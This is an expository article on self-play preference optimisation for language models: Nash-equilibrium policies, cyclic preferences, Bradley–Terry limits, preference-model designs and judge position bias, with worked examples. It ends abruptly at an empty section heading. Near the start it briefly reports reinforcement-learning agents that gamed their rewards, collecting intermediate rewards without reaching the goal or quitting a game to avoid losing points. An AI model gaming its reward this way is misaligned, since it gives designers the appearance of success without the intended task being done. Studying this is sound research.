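# Self-play preference optimisation and Nash-equilibrium policies when preferences are non-transitive

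## Why preferences can be treated as a game

Self-play preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons between responses. Each training example records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. The methods treat these comparisons as the results of a game between two language models, in which a model scores when the judge prefers its response. Training aims for a model that no other model beats more than half the time. The approach grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of fitting language models to human judgements, but its central idea is older and comes from voting theory.

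### From comparisons to a single score

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that grades what the system does. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a helpful answer, and a slightly wrong one leads to unwanted behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, or left a game early to avoid losing points. People find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to write a formula. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues proposed inferring the objective from such judgements. A 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues became the usual reference for the modern version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

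Language model developers take a prompt x, sample two responses and ask an annotator to pick one. If annotators rank a longer list, developers usually break the ranking into pairs. Pooling many annotators' labels gives an estimate of the preference function P(y≻y'), the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y'. For any pair, P(y≻y') + P(y'≻y) = 1.

The language model being trained is treated as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt x. For example, a policy might always give response A, or give A or B with equal probability. The formulas below hold the prompt fixed, so they omit x.

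Standard RLHF turns the comparisons into one score per response before it trains the policy. It does so through the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response y has a score r(y), and score differences fix every preference probability:

P(y≻y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores are each preferred with probability one half, and a response that leads by 2.2 is preferred with probability about 0.9. Developers train a network, the reward model, to produce the scores by minimising the average of −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over the data, where y⁺ is the response the annotator picked and y⁻ is the one they rejected.

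They then adjust the policy so that it earns high scores without moving far from a fixed starting model, the reference policy π_ref. The objective to maximise is

(average of r(y) for y drawn from π) − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

KL is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under π and its probability under π_ref, averaged over responses drawn from π. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If the reference spreads its probability equally over three responses, a policy that always gives the same one has a divergence of log 3, or about 1.10, and a policy that picks between two of them with equal probability has a divergence of about 0.41.

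This objective has an exact solution, which Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write out for the case where every response has its own adjustable probability: π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from that solution and runs it backwards. Solving for the score gives r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, which leaves

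P(y≻y') = σ(τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − τ log(π(y')/π_ref(y'))).

DPO lets developers fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, but the policy now provides the score.

### What one score cannot represent

A cycle is a pattern in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Bradley–Terry scores cannot produce one:

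Suppose each response has a scalar reward r, and the response with the higher reward is the one preferred more than half the time. If P(A≻B) > ½ and P(B≻C) > ½, then r(A) > r(B) > r(C). It follows that P(A≻C) > ½, so C cannot usually beat A.

Suppose the true preferences among three responses are P(A≻B) = 0.9, P(B≻C) = 0.7 and P(C≻A) = 0.6. A reward model with unlimited data and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would settle on these probabilities:

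| Pair | True preference | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The fit ranks A first, C second and B last, which is the wrong order for two of the three pairs. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the RLHF solution gives A 99.5% of the time, and a policy that always gives C beats it in almost 60% of comparisons.

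The ranking also depends on which responses happened to be in the data. Given unlimited data and a free score for every response, a Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by their average chance of beating a response drawn from the comparison pool. Voting theorists call this average the Borda score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out this result, which has roots in Zermelo's work. In an even pool, A has the highest score, 0.60. If B makes up only a tenth of the pool and A and C share the rest equally, A drops to 0.495 and C ranks first with 0.525, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

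Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove more generally that the learned reward depends on the distribution of sampled responses whenever the true preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry form. They propose instead training a preference model that takes both responses as input and estimates P(y≻y') directly. This model would not depend on that distribution if the data were perfect, but they acknowledge that some dependence remains with finite data because the estimate is more accurate where there are more comparisons.

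### How consistent people produce a cycle

A group's preferences can be cyclic even when each member ranks the options consistently. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three people and three colours. From best to worst, Ana ranks them red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. Each colour loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other option more than half the time.

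A group of people with fixed rankings could not produce the numbers for A, B and C above. Each person could agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three proportions could add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.2, so at least a fifth of the judges would have to have circular preferences themselves. Psychologists have studied whether individuals have such preferences since at least Tversky's work of 1969. An automated judge that compares two responses at a time could also produce these numbers, because its verdict on one pair need not be consistent with its verdicts on the others. The game defined below works in either case, because it requires only that the two probabilities for each pair add up to one.

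The usual pipeline treats conflicting labels as noisy measurements of one shared truth. Halpern and colleagues grant that this has worked well on tasks where annotators mostly agree. When annotators value different things, fitting one score to their labels amounts to holding an election under a voting rule that nobody deliberately chose. A later section examines how often real preference data contain cycles.

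### The preference game

The preference function already has the form of a payoff table. Write the player's response in the row, the opponent's in the column, and the probability that the judge prefers the player's response in the cell:

| | Opponent gives A | Opponent gives B | Opponent gives C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player gives A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Player gives B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Player gives C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

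Munos and colleagues let each player choose a whole policy rather than one response. The payoff to π against π' is its win rate, the probability that the judge prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π':

P(π≻π') = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) π'(y') P(y≻y').

A policy that mixes A and B equally has a win rate of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55 against one that always gives C. With many prompts, the payoff is the win rate averaged over prompts. The opponent receives 1 − P(π≻π'), so the payoffs always add up to one and the game is a two-player constant-sum game. Subtracting one half from every payoff gives a zero-sum game with the same best strategies, and papers use the two versions interchangeably.

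A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The preference game is symmetric: both players have the same policies to choose from, and swapping their seats swaps their payoffs. Both can therefore use the same policy π⋆ at equilibrium, and the condition becomes

P(π⋆≻π) ≥ ½ for every policy π.

A Nash-equilibrium policy π⋆ is one that no rival policy beats more than half the time. Always choosing A, always choosing B and always choosing C all fail this condition, because each response loses to one of the others. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists if players can randomise, and a language model randomises whenever it samples a response.

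*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as changing from maximising an unobserved utility to not being dominated. This standard is relative. If every available response is poor, the equilibrium policy is only the hardest of the poor ones to beat. Any bias in the judge also carries over to the equilibrium.

To measure how far a policy is from equilibrium, researchers use the duality gap:

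DualGap(π) = max over π' of P(π'≻π) − min over π'' of P(π≻π'').

The duality gap of a policy π is the highest win rate any opponent can reach against π, minus π's lowest win rate against any opponent. It equals zero exactly when π is an equilibrium policy. Because the game is symmetric, the gap is also twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half. "Always A" has a gap of 0.2, since C beats it with probability 0.6. "Always C" has a gap of 0.4, and "always B" has a gap of 0.8.

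Most training methods also carry over the KL penalty from RLHF. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for it: a preference model is more accurate on responses like those in its training data, and developers may want to stay close to a policy they know to be safe. The payoff in this regularised game is

P(π≻π') − τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π'‖π_ref),

so each player pays for its own distance from the reference and profits from the opponent's. The game without the penalty is the original game. Munos and colleagues prove that the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, whereas exact ties can leave the original game with several. The two equilibria generally differ, and much of the later research concerns how to get from one to the other.

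### Why one model can play both sides

In reinforcement learning, self-play means that an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces its best-known successes to Go, chess, poker and video games. The preference game has a far simpler structure than any of these, because each side produces only one response and the game ends once the judge has compared them.

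Solving this game requires training only one strategy, rather than the usual one per player. Zhou and colleagues point out that because P(y≻y') + P(y'≻y) = 1, both players have the same update rule, so two strategies that start out equal stay equal. In practice, a developer samples several responses to a prompt from the current model and has a preference model compare them. An update then raises the probability of responses that tend to win and lowers that of responses that tend to lose. The updated model supplies both sides of the next round, though some methods draw the opponent's responses from an earlier version or from a blend of the current model and the reference policy.

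These methods differ from an intermediate step, identity preference optimisation (IPO), in that their opponent changes during training. IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the assumption of one score per response and maximises a win rate against a fixed distribution of responses. Cai and colleagues note that this gives no protection against stronger opponents. If the fixed opponent always gives B, the best reply is A, with a win rate of 0.9, but training never compares A with C, which beats it. Self-play exposes the policy to C once the model starts producing it. Whether the updates then converge or keep cycling is a separate problem that symmetry does not solve.

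### Voting, bandits and language models

The equilibrium of this game has been found several times. Germain Kreweras introduced it in voting theory in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it systematically in the 1980s under the name maximal lottery. They studied how a group should choose when majority preferences form a cycle, and proposed drawing the winner at random from a maximal lottery. This is a distribution over candidates whose expected majority margin against every other distribution is at least zero. The margin of y over y' is P(y≻y') − P(y'≻y) = 2P(y≻y') − 1, so a margin of at least zero is the same as a win rate of at least one half.

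Computer scientists arrived at the same concept through work on web search. A search engine can show a user a blend of two rankings and observe which one attracts more clicks, and this relative feedback is more reliable than absolute ratings. Yue and colleagues formalised the problem in 2009 as "dueling bandits", in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best. Most later work assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, dropped that assumption and sought a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy, which they named the von Neumann winner. They also extended the problem to decisions that depend on context, as a response depends on a prompt.

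One of their algorithms ran two copies of a standard learning method against each other, an approach that Ailon and colleagues had earlier called sparring. It needed time and memory proportional to the number of candidate policies, which made it impractical for large policy classes. Two further algorithms reduced this to the logarithm of that number, provided the learner could use a routine that solves classification problems over the whole class.

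Researchers began applying this game-based approach to language models in 2023. Wang and colleagues showed in theory how to reduce learning from general preferences to finding the equilibrium of a special kind of two-player game. Munos and colleagues, whose paper first circulated the same year, turned the idea into a training procedure for language models and tested it on text summarisation. In 2024, Swamy and colleagues (SPO), Rosset and colleagues (DNO) and Wu and colleagues (SPPO) introduced algorithms that mostly replaced explicit estimation of win rates with simpler regression-style training. In 2025, Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning from human feedback and its variants, including SPO, approximate maximal lotteries.

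## What the equilibrium policy is and how to compute it

The equilibrium policy is the policy with the best worst case. Munos and colleagues define it as

π⋆ = arg max over π of (min over π' of P(π≻π')).

The equilibrium policy is the one with the highest worst-case win rate, which is its win rate against the opponent that beats it most often. To find a policy's worst case, we need to check only opponents that always give the same response. A win rate against a mixture of responses is an average of the win rates against each of them, so at least one single response is as hard to beat as the mixture.

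### Why the best worst case is one half

Suppose neither player may randomise in the game with P(A≻B) = 0.9, P(B≻C) = 0.7 and P(C≻A) = 0.6. The lowest win probability is 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C, so a player who commits first should choose A, which wins at least 40% of the time. If the opponent commits first, its safest choice is also A, and the player can answer with C and win 60% of the time, 20 percentage points more than the player can guarantee by committing first.

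Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, once both players can randomise, a player can secure the same win rate whether it commits to its policy first or second.

By symmetry, that win rate is one half. Any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, because P(π≻π) + P(π≻π) = 1. A player who moves second can copy the first player's policy, so the first player can guarantee at most one half and the second at least one half. These two guaranteed win rates are equal, so both must be one half, and some policy π⋆ achieves at least that against every opponent.

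The guarantee also holds for each prompt separately, provided the policy can treat each prompt independently. If some response beat π⋆ on one prompt, an opponent could give that response there, copy π⋆ on all other prompts, and beat π⋆ overall.

### Solving the three-response game

Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which a policy gives A, B and C. Its win rates against the three fixed opponents are:

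- against "always A": 0.5a + 0.1b + 0.6c
- against "always B": 0.9a + 0.5b + 0.3c
- against "always C": 0.4a + 0.7b + 0.5c

An equilibrium policy needs all three to be at least 0.5. Because a + b + c = 1, subtracting 0.5 from each line leaves

0.1c − 0.4b ≥ 0, 0.4a − 0.2c ≥ 0, and 0.2b − 0.1a ≥ 0.

These conditions amount to c ≥ 4b, a ≥ c/2 and b ≥ a/2. Together they give a ≥ c/2 ≥ 2b ≥ a, so all three must be equalities. Then c = 4b and a = 2b, and since the probabilities add up to one, the only equilibrium gives A with probability 2/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 4/7.

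The coefficients 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 are the margins by which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, measured from one half. (The voting-theory margin is twice as large, which makes no difference to the result.) In any three-way cycle, the equilibrium weights each response in proportion to the margin between the other two. Substituting the weights back in confirms the solution:

| Opponent | Win rate of the equilibrium policy |
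|---|---|
| Always A | (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6) / 7 = 0.5 |
| Always B | (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3) / 7 = 0.5 |
| Always C | (2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.5) / 7 = 0.5 |

A response's weight is therefore a poor guide to its strength. If A beat B every time instead of 90% of the time, A's share would fall from 2/7 to 1/4, while C's would rise from 4/7 to 5/8. "Always A" would be a stronger opponent, so the mixture would need more C to hold its win rate to one half.

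### What a 50% guarantee allows

An equilibrium policy never loses on average to another policy, but it may only tie. The equilibrium policy above wins exactly half the time against every policy made up of A, B and C. In general, each response that an equilibrium policy uses wins exactly half the time against that policy. None of these responses can win more than half the time, and their weighted average win rate is one half because it is the policy's win rate against itself, so none can win less than half the time either.

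The equilibrium policy can win more than 50% of the time only against responses outside its mixture. Suppose a fourth response, D, loses to each of A, B and C 90% of the time. The equilibrium stays the same, and it beats "always D" 90% of the time. A model at equilibrium could therefore have a high win rate against an older, weaker model and only 50% against its strongest rival.

The equilibrium policy does not take full advantage of a predictably weak opponent. Against "always B", it wins only 50% of the time, while "always A" wins 90%. The guarantee also holds only if the opponent chooses its response without seeing the policy's. An opponent who saw it first would answer A with C, B with A and C with B, and would win 70% of the time.

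### Comparison with maximising a score

As the previous section showed, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first when pairs are sampled evenly. Halpern and colleagues add that reward maximisation without a KL penalty puts all the probability on the response with the highest average win rate. Here that response is A, so the policy always gives A and loses to C 60% of the time.

The equilibrium policy has a better worst-case win rate than "always A", at 50% instead of 40%. When the two play each other, each wins 50% of the time. Against an opponent who picks A, B and C with equal probability, "always A" does better, winning 60% of the time while the equilibrium policy wins 50%.

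Munos and colleagues describe a cycle in which the difference matters more. Their population has three groups, each with one firm preference and no other opinions. The first group prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium probabilities are 34% for response 1, 34% for response 2 and 32% for response 3. Reward maximisation gives response 1 every time. If the shares shift to 34%, 33% and 33%, reward maximisation switches entirely to response 2, while the equilibrium probabilities change by no more than two percentage points.

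Even without a cycle, the response with the highest score may not be the one that beats every other by majority vote. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five labellers. Two rank the responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, and the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium policy always gives it. But response 1 has a higher average win rate, 70% against response 3's 60%, because all five labellers prefer it to response 2. A fully optimised reward-based policy therefore always gives response 1.

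### When the equilibrium is a single response

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie exactly, an equilibrium policy must randomise unless there is a Condorcet winner. If there is one, the equilibrium is unique and the policy always gives the winning response.

If always giving y⋆ is an equilibrium, then y⋆ beats every other response at least half the time, and since there are no ties, more than half the time, so y⋆ is a Condorcet winner. Conversely, if y⋆ is a Condorcet winner, no response beats it more than half the time, so always giving y⋆ is an equilibrium. This equilibrium is unique because any other policy sometimes gives a different response, and therefore loses to "always y⋆" more than half the time.

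It is tempting to conclude that a cycle always forces a mixture. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample with four responses, here called W, X, Y and Z. Each cell shows the probability that the response in the row beats the response in the column:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| X | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Y | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Z | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

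W beats X, X beats Y and Y beats W, but Z beats all three. Z is therefore a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy always gives Z despite the cycle. Without Z, the margin rule would give W 1/6 of the time, X 2/3 and Y 1/6.

Conversely, if there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the preferences must contain a cycle. Every response is then beaten by some other response, so a path can always move from one response to another that beats it. Because there are finitely many responses, the path must eventually return to one it has already visited.

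More generally, Liu and colleagues show that the responses divide into ordered groups, each of which is either a single response or a cycle. Every member of a higher group beats every member of a lower one. An equilibrium policy uses only responses from the top group, but not necessarily all of them. In another of their examples, four responses form a cycle, but the equilibrium policy gives three of them with probability 1/3 each and never gives the fourth. The policy beats that fourth response in 5/9 of comparisons.

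They also estimate how often a Condorcet winner exists when labellers rank responses at random. In their model, each labeller ranks responses by drawing them one at a time, with fixed weights that make some more likely to be drawn early. For a fixed number of labellers, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls to zero as the number of responses n grows. Up to logarithmic factors, it falls like 1/√n for three labellers and 1/n for any even number of labellers from four upwards. They conclude that equilibrium policies will usually be mixed. The result assumes the weights stay within fixed limits, so that no response becomes arbitrarily better than the rest. A prompt with one clearly correct answer may violate this assumption.

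### Computing the equilibrium of a larger game

Beyond three responses there is no simple margin rule, partly because it isn't known in advance which responses have zero probability. For a finite list y_1, …, y_N, a computer can find the equilibrium with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

maximise v, subject to Σ_j π(y_j) P(y_j≻y_i) ≥ v for every i,

where the probabilities π(y_j) are non-negative and add up to one. Each constraint requires a win rate of at least v against one fixed response. The highest achievable v is one half.

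*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) applies this to language models without any training. Its Best-of-Nash method samples N responses to a prompt from a base model, uses a preference model to compare every pair (2,016 pairs when N = 64), solves the linear program and returns a distribution over the responses. A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated small updates that raise the probability of responses that beat the current mixture, and then averages the mixtures. It resembles the training methods in later sections, except that it updates the N probabilities instead of a model's parameters.

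They tested both methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, using an 8-billion-parameter base model. A language model judged each output against a reference answer from the dataset, and draws counted as half a win:

| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summarisation) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
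| UltraFeedback (instruction following) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

These are clear gains over the base model, but they do not show whether the policy is an equilibrium, because the win rate is measured against one fixed set of reference answers rather than the worst-case opponent.

The error guarantee for Best-of-Nash depends on ε, the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the base model. It also depends on C, which measures how well the base model covers the possible responses and is one divided by the probability of the rarest response. With at least 4 log(2/ε) × C samples, the duality gap of Best-of-Nash is at most 3εC. For three equally likely responses and an error of 0.02, this requires 56 samples and guarantees a gap of at most 0.18, only slightly below the 0.2 of "always A" in the running example. Over everything a language model could write, C is too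 large for the bound to be useful. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case, because the same imperfect estimates can be consistent with two sets of true preferences that have different winners.

Small errors in the preference estimates can also change the equilibrium abruptly. If P(C≻A) were 0.501 instead of 0.6, the equilibrium policy would choose A about a third of the time and C about two thirds. At 0.499, A becomes the Condorcet winner and the policy always chooses it. The equilibrium in Munos and colleagues' example therefore changes smoothly only while no majority preference reverses. The jump has little effect on worst-case performance, because even at 0.501 the duality gap of "always A" is only 0.002, but it makes the policy's behaviour hard to predict from noisy data.

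A penalty term can remove such jumps. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of game to identify the best AI agents for a given prompt or group of users, and adds a strongly convex penalty. Such a penalty curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, as the sum of the squared probabilities does. The equilibrium is then unique and moves at most in proportion to changes in the payoffs, with a looser limit for a weaker penalty.

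### Randomised answers and sampling temperature

When the equilibrium is mixed, a deployed model has to give different answers to the same prompt. Of every seven users who ask the question in the running example, on average two receive A, one receives B and four receive C. A user who asks once sees only one answer, with no indication that the model gives others. The section on choosing a target discusses whether this is desirable.

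The 50% guarantee depends on preserving these proportions, and a common deployment setting changes them. Sampling temperature T controls how random a model's output is. Applied to whole responses, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the most likely response, and a temperature of zero selects it every time. Applied to the equilibrium policy, this gives:

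| Temperature | A | B | C | Best opponent | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 23% | 45% | Always A | 55% |
| 1 | 29% | 14% | 57% | Any | 50% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 9% | 66% | Always B | 53% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 5% | 76% | Always B | 58% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | Always B | 70% |

At temperature zero, the equilibrium policy becomes "always C", which loses to B 70% of the time. The reward-maximising policy, "always A", loses at most 60% of the time against any opponent. A developer who trains towards a mixed equilibrium and then deploys the model at temperature zero can therefore end up with a more beatable model than reward maximisation would have produced.

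Language models apply temperature to each token, a word or piece of a word, as they write, so the table is exact only if the three responses begin with different tokens and do not vary after that. Otherwise the result also depends on wording. Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates of a response do not affect maximal lotteries, so four equivalent wordings of C could share its 4/7 equally. Each would then have a probability of 1/7, and A, with a single wording at 2/7, would be the most likely text.

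The most probable response under the equilibrium policy is therefore a poor choice when an application needs one fixed answer per prompt. The response with the highest worst-case win rate is safer. In this game that is A, which wins at least 40% of the time against any opponent, compared with at least 30% for C.

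## Building a preference model and testing it for cycles

So far the preference function has been a table of known numbers, but in practice developers have to estimate it with a preference model. Training then solves the game defined by that estimate, so a cycle that exists only in the estimate affects the equilibrium policy as much as a real one. A real cycle has no effect if the model cannot represent it.

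### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

The most direct approach is to train a classifier on pairs of responses. A widely used example is PairRM, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has about 0.4 billion parameters, far fewer than most of the language models it helps to train. It reads the prompt and both responses as one piece of text and outputs a score for one response relative to the other, which the logistic function σ turns into a probability. Training minimises the average of −log P(y⁺≻y⁻), as for a reward model, but the score for a pair need not be the difference between two separate scores.

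PairRM's relative scores therefore need not add up. The log-odds of a preference are s(y, y') = log(P(y≻y') / P(y'≻y)). In the running example, s(A, B) is 2.20 and s(B, C) is 0.85. Under the Bradley–Terry model, s(A, C) must be their sum, so A would beat C about 95% of the time. A pairwise classifier can instead learn the true value, −0.41, which corresponds to P(A≻C) = 0.4.

Developers can also use a general-purpose language model as the judge. Munos and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert rater, show it a text with two summaries, and ask it to answer "1" or "2". They suggest starting with such a judge and fine-tuning it on human comparisons.

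Both approaches process each pair of responses separately, so comparing K responses with one another takes K(K−1)/2 comparisons. Some training methods sample five responses per prompt to estimate win rates, which takes 10 comparisons.

### Position bias and scoring both orders

The preference game requires P(y≻y') + P(y'≻y) = 1, but a model that reads two responses in sequence does not guarantee this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, attribute the problem to language models encoding each word's position and letting later words draw on earlier ones but not the reverse, so swapping the responses changes the computation. Shuffling the order during training helps, but they report that the output remains highly asymmetric. Large models used as judges have the same weakness. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that,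 in every format tested, GPT-4o tended to favour responses shown earlier.

Position bias can make preferences look cyclic when they are not. Suppose three responses are equally good, and a judge picks whichever it reads first 60% of the time. If the developer shows A before B, B before C and C before A, the judge appears to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.6. Position bias can also invalidate the proof that the best guaranteed win rate is one half, because a policy whose response always comes first wins 60% of the time against its own copy.

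The usual remedy is to score both orders. Let q(y, y') be the probability that the judge picks y when y comes first and y' second. The corrected estimate is

P(y≻y') = ½ [q(y, y') + 1 − q(y', y)].

The estimates for a pair now add up to one by construction, and in the example above every preference returns to 0.5. The correction doubles the number of calls to the judge. It can also weaken strong preferences. If the bias adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.96 in one order and 0.77 in the other, which average to 0.86. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers 0.9 exactly.

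The benefit of scoring each pair of responses in both orders depends on the judge. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared this method with choosing one order at random. Scoring both orders reduced cycles by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased them for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts depended on the order of the responses. Averaging such verdicts often gives a value close to 0.5, so a tiny difference decides which response wins.

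### An embedding that can represent a cycle

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues avoids position bias by never putting two responses in the same input. It reads each response with the prompt and turns it into a vector, a list of numbers. With two numbers per response, the score for a pair is

s(y, y') = v₁v'₂ − v₂v'₁,

where (v₁, v₂) is the vector for y and (v'₁, v'₂) is the vector for y'. Swapping the responses only changes the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to one.

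If we draw the vectors as arrows from the origin, the score is the product of their lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. A response therefore beats any response that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three arrows spread around the circle can each beat the next, which makes a cycle. The running example needs only these vectors:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (0, 2.197)
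- C = (−0.386, −0.405)

The formula gives s(A, B) = 2.197, s(B, C) = 0.848 and s(C, A) = 0.405, which correspond to the original probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If every second coordinate is the same constant c, the score is c(r − r') and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Larger sets of responses may need longer vectors. The model splits a longer vector into pairs of coordinates, applies the same formula to each pair and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k coordinates are enough to represent any pattern of preferences among k responses. A separate component uses the prompt to set the weight of each pair of coordinates. The language model runs once per response instead of once per pair of responses, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute. On cyclic data that Zhang and colleagues constructed, the model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley–Terry model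 did no better than guessing.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The General Preference Model uses the same vectors to represent overall quality and cycles. These can conflict when one response beats every member of a cycle, as Z did in the earlier four-response example. With two coordinates, the members of the cycle surround the origin, but any response beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it. No position lets Z beat every member, so the model needs at least four coordinates.

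Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore model the two parts separately. They use a 2019 result by Balduzzi and colleagues, which splits any set of antisymmetric scores into a ranking and a remainder. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each response y, average s(y, y') over all the responses y', including y itself. Call this average f(y).
2. Take f(y) − f(y') as the transitive part of each score. It behaves like a difference between two rewards.
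3. Subtract the transitive part from the original score. What is left is the cyclic part, which averages zero for every response.

For the running example, f is 0.60 for A, −0.45 for B and −0.15 for C, which gives:

| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |

The transitive part ranks A first, C second and B last, the same order as the Bradley–Terry fit. The cyclic part is the same size for all three pairs and is large enough to reverse the preference in two of them. If the cyclic part were below 0.74, A would beat C and there would be no cycle.

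The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model learns the reward and cyclic parts together. A shared language model takes the prompt and one response as input. One output layer gives a reward, clipped to a fixed range, and another gives a vector, rescaled to length one. A third output, which depends only on the prompt, sets the strength of the cyclic part. To compare two responses, the model adds the difference between their rewards to the General Preference Model's score for their vectors. All the components are trained on ordinary comparison data. The model can represent the running example exactly with one reward and two vector coordinates per response, placing the three vectors 120 degrees apart.

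Huang and colleagues also claim that the General Preference Model cannot represent a dominant response alongside certain cycles, however many coordinates the model has. Their proof does not establish this, because it considers only one placement of the vectors, which repeats the same circle in every pair of coordinates. With four or more coordinates, the same cycle would fit into one pair and leave another free for the dominant response.

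They trained each type of model on the same 80,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model has to pick the best of four responses. The scores are average accuracies over six subject areas:

| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, 2 coordinates | 55.32% | 70.08% |
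| General Preference Model, 4 coordinates | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, 2 coordinates plus reward | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, 4 coordinates plus reward | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The hybrid model beats the best alternative by only 1.23 points on the smaller base model and 0.85 on the larger one. When Huang and colleagues removed the limit on vector length from the four-coordinate Llama version, its score rose from 70.67% to 71.25%, higher than any full model's. If removing a supposedly useful component can add more than half a point, chance variation between training runs could account for much of the 0.85-point gain. They also highlight the model's lead on questions with several equally valid answers, 74.51% against 73.53%. Scores in that category are all multiples of 1/102, so this lead appears to come from a single question.

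The two learned parts also do not measure how cyclic the data are, because the vectors represent a pure cycle only if they average zero. In one trained model their average was (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of about 0.53 when each vector has length one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic component may therefore contain some of the ranking.

### Introducing the cycle gradually

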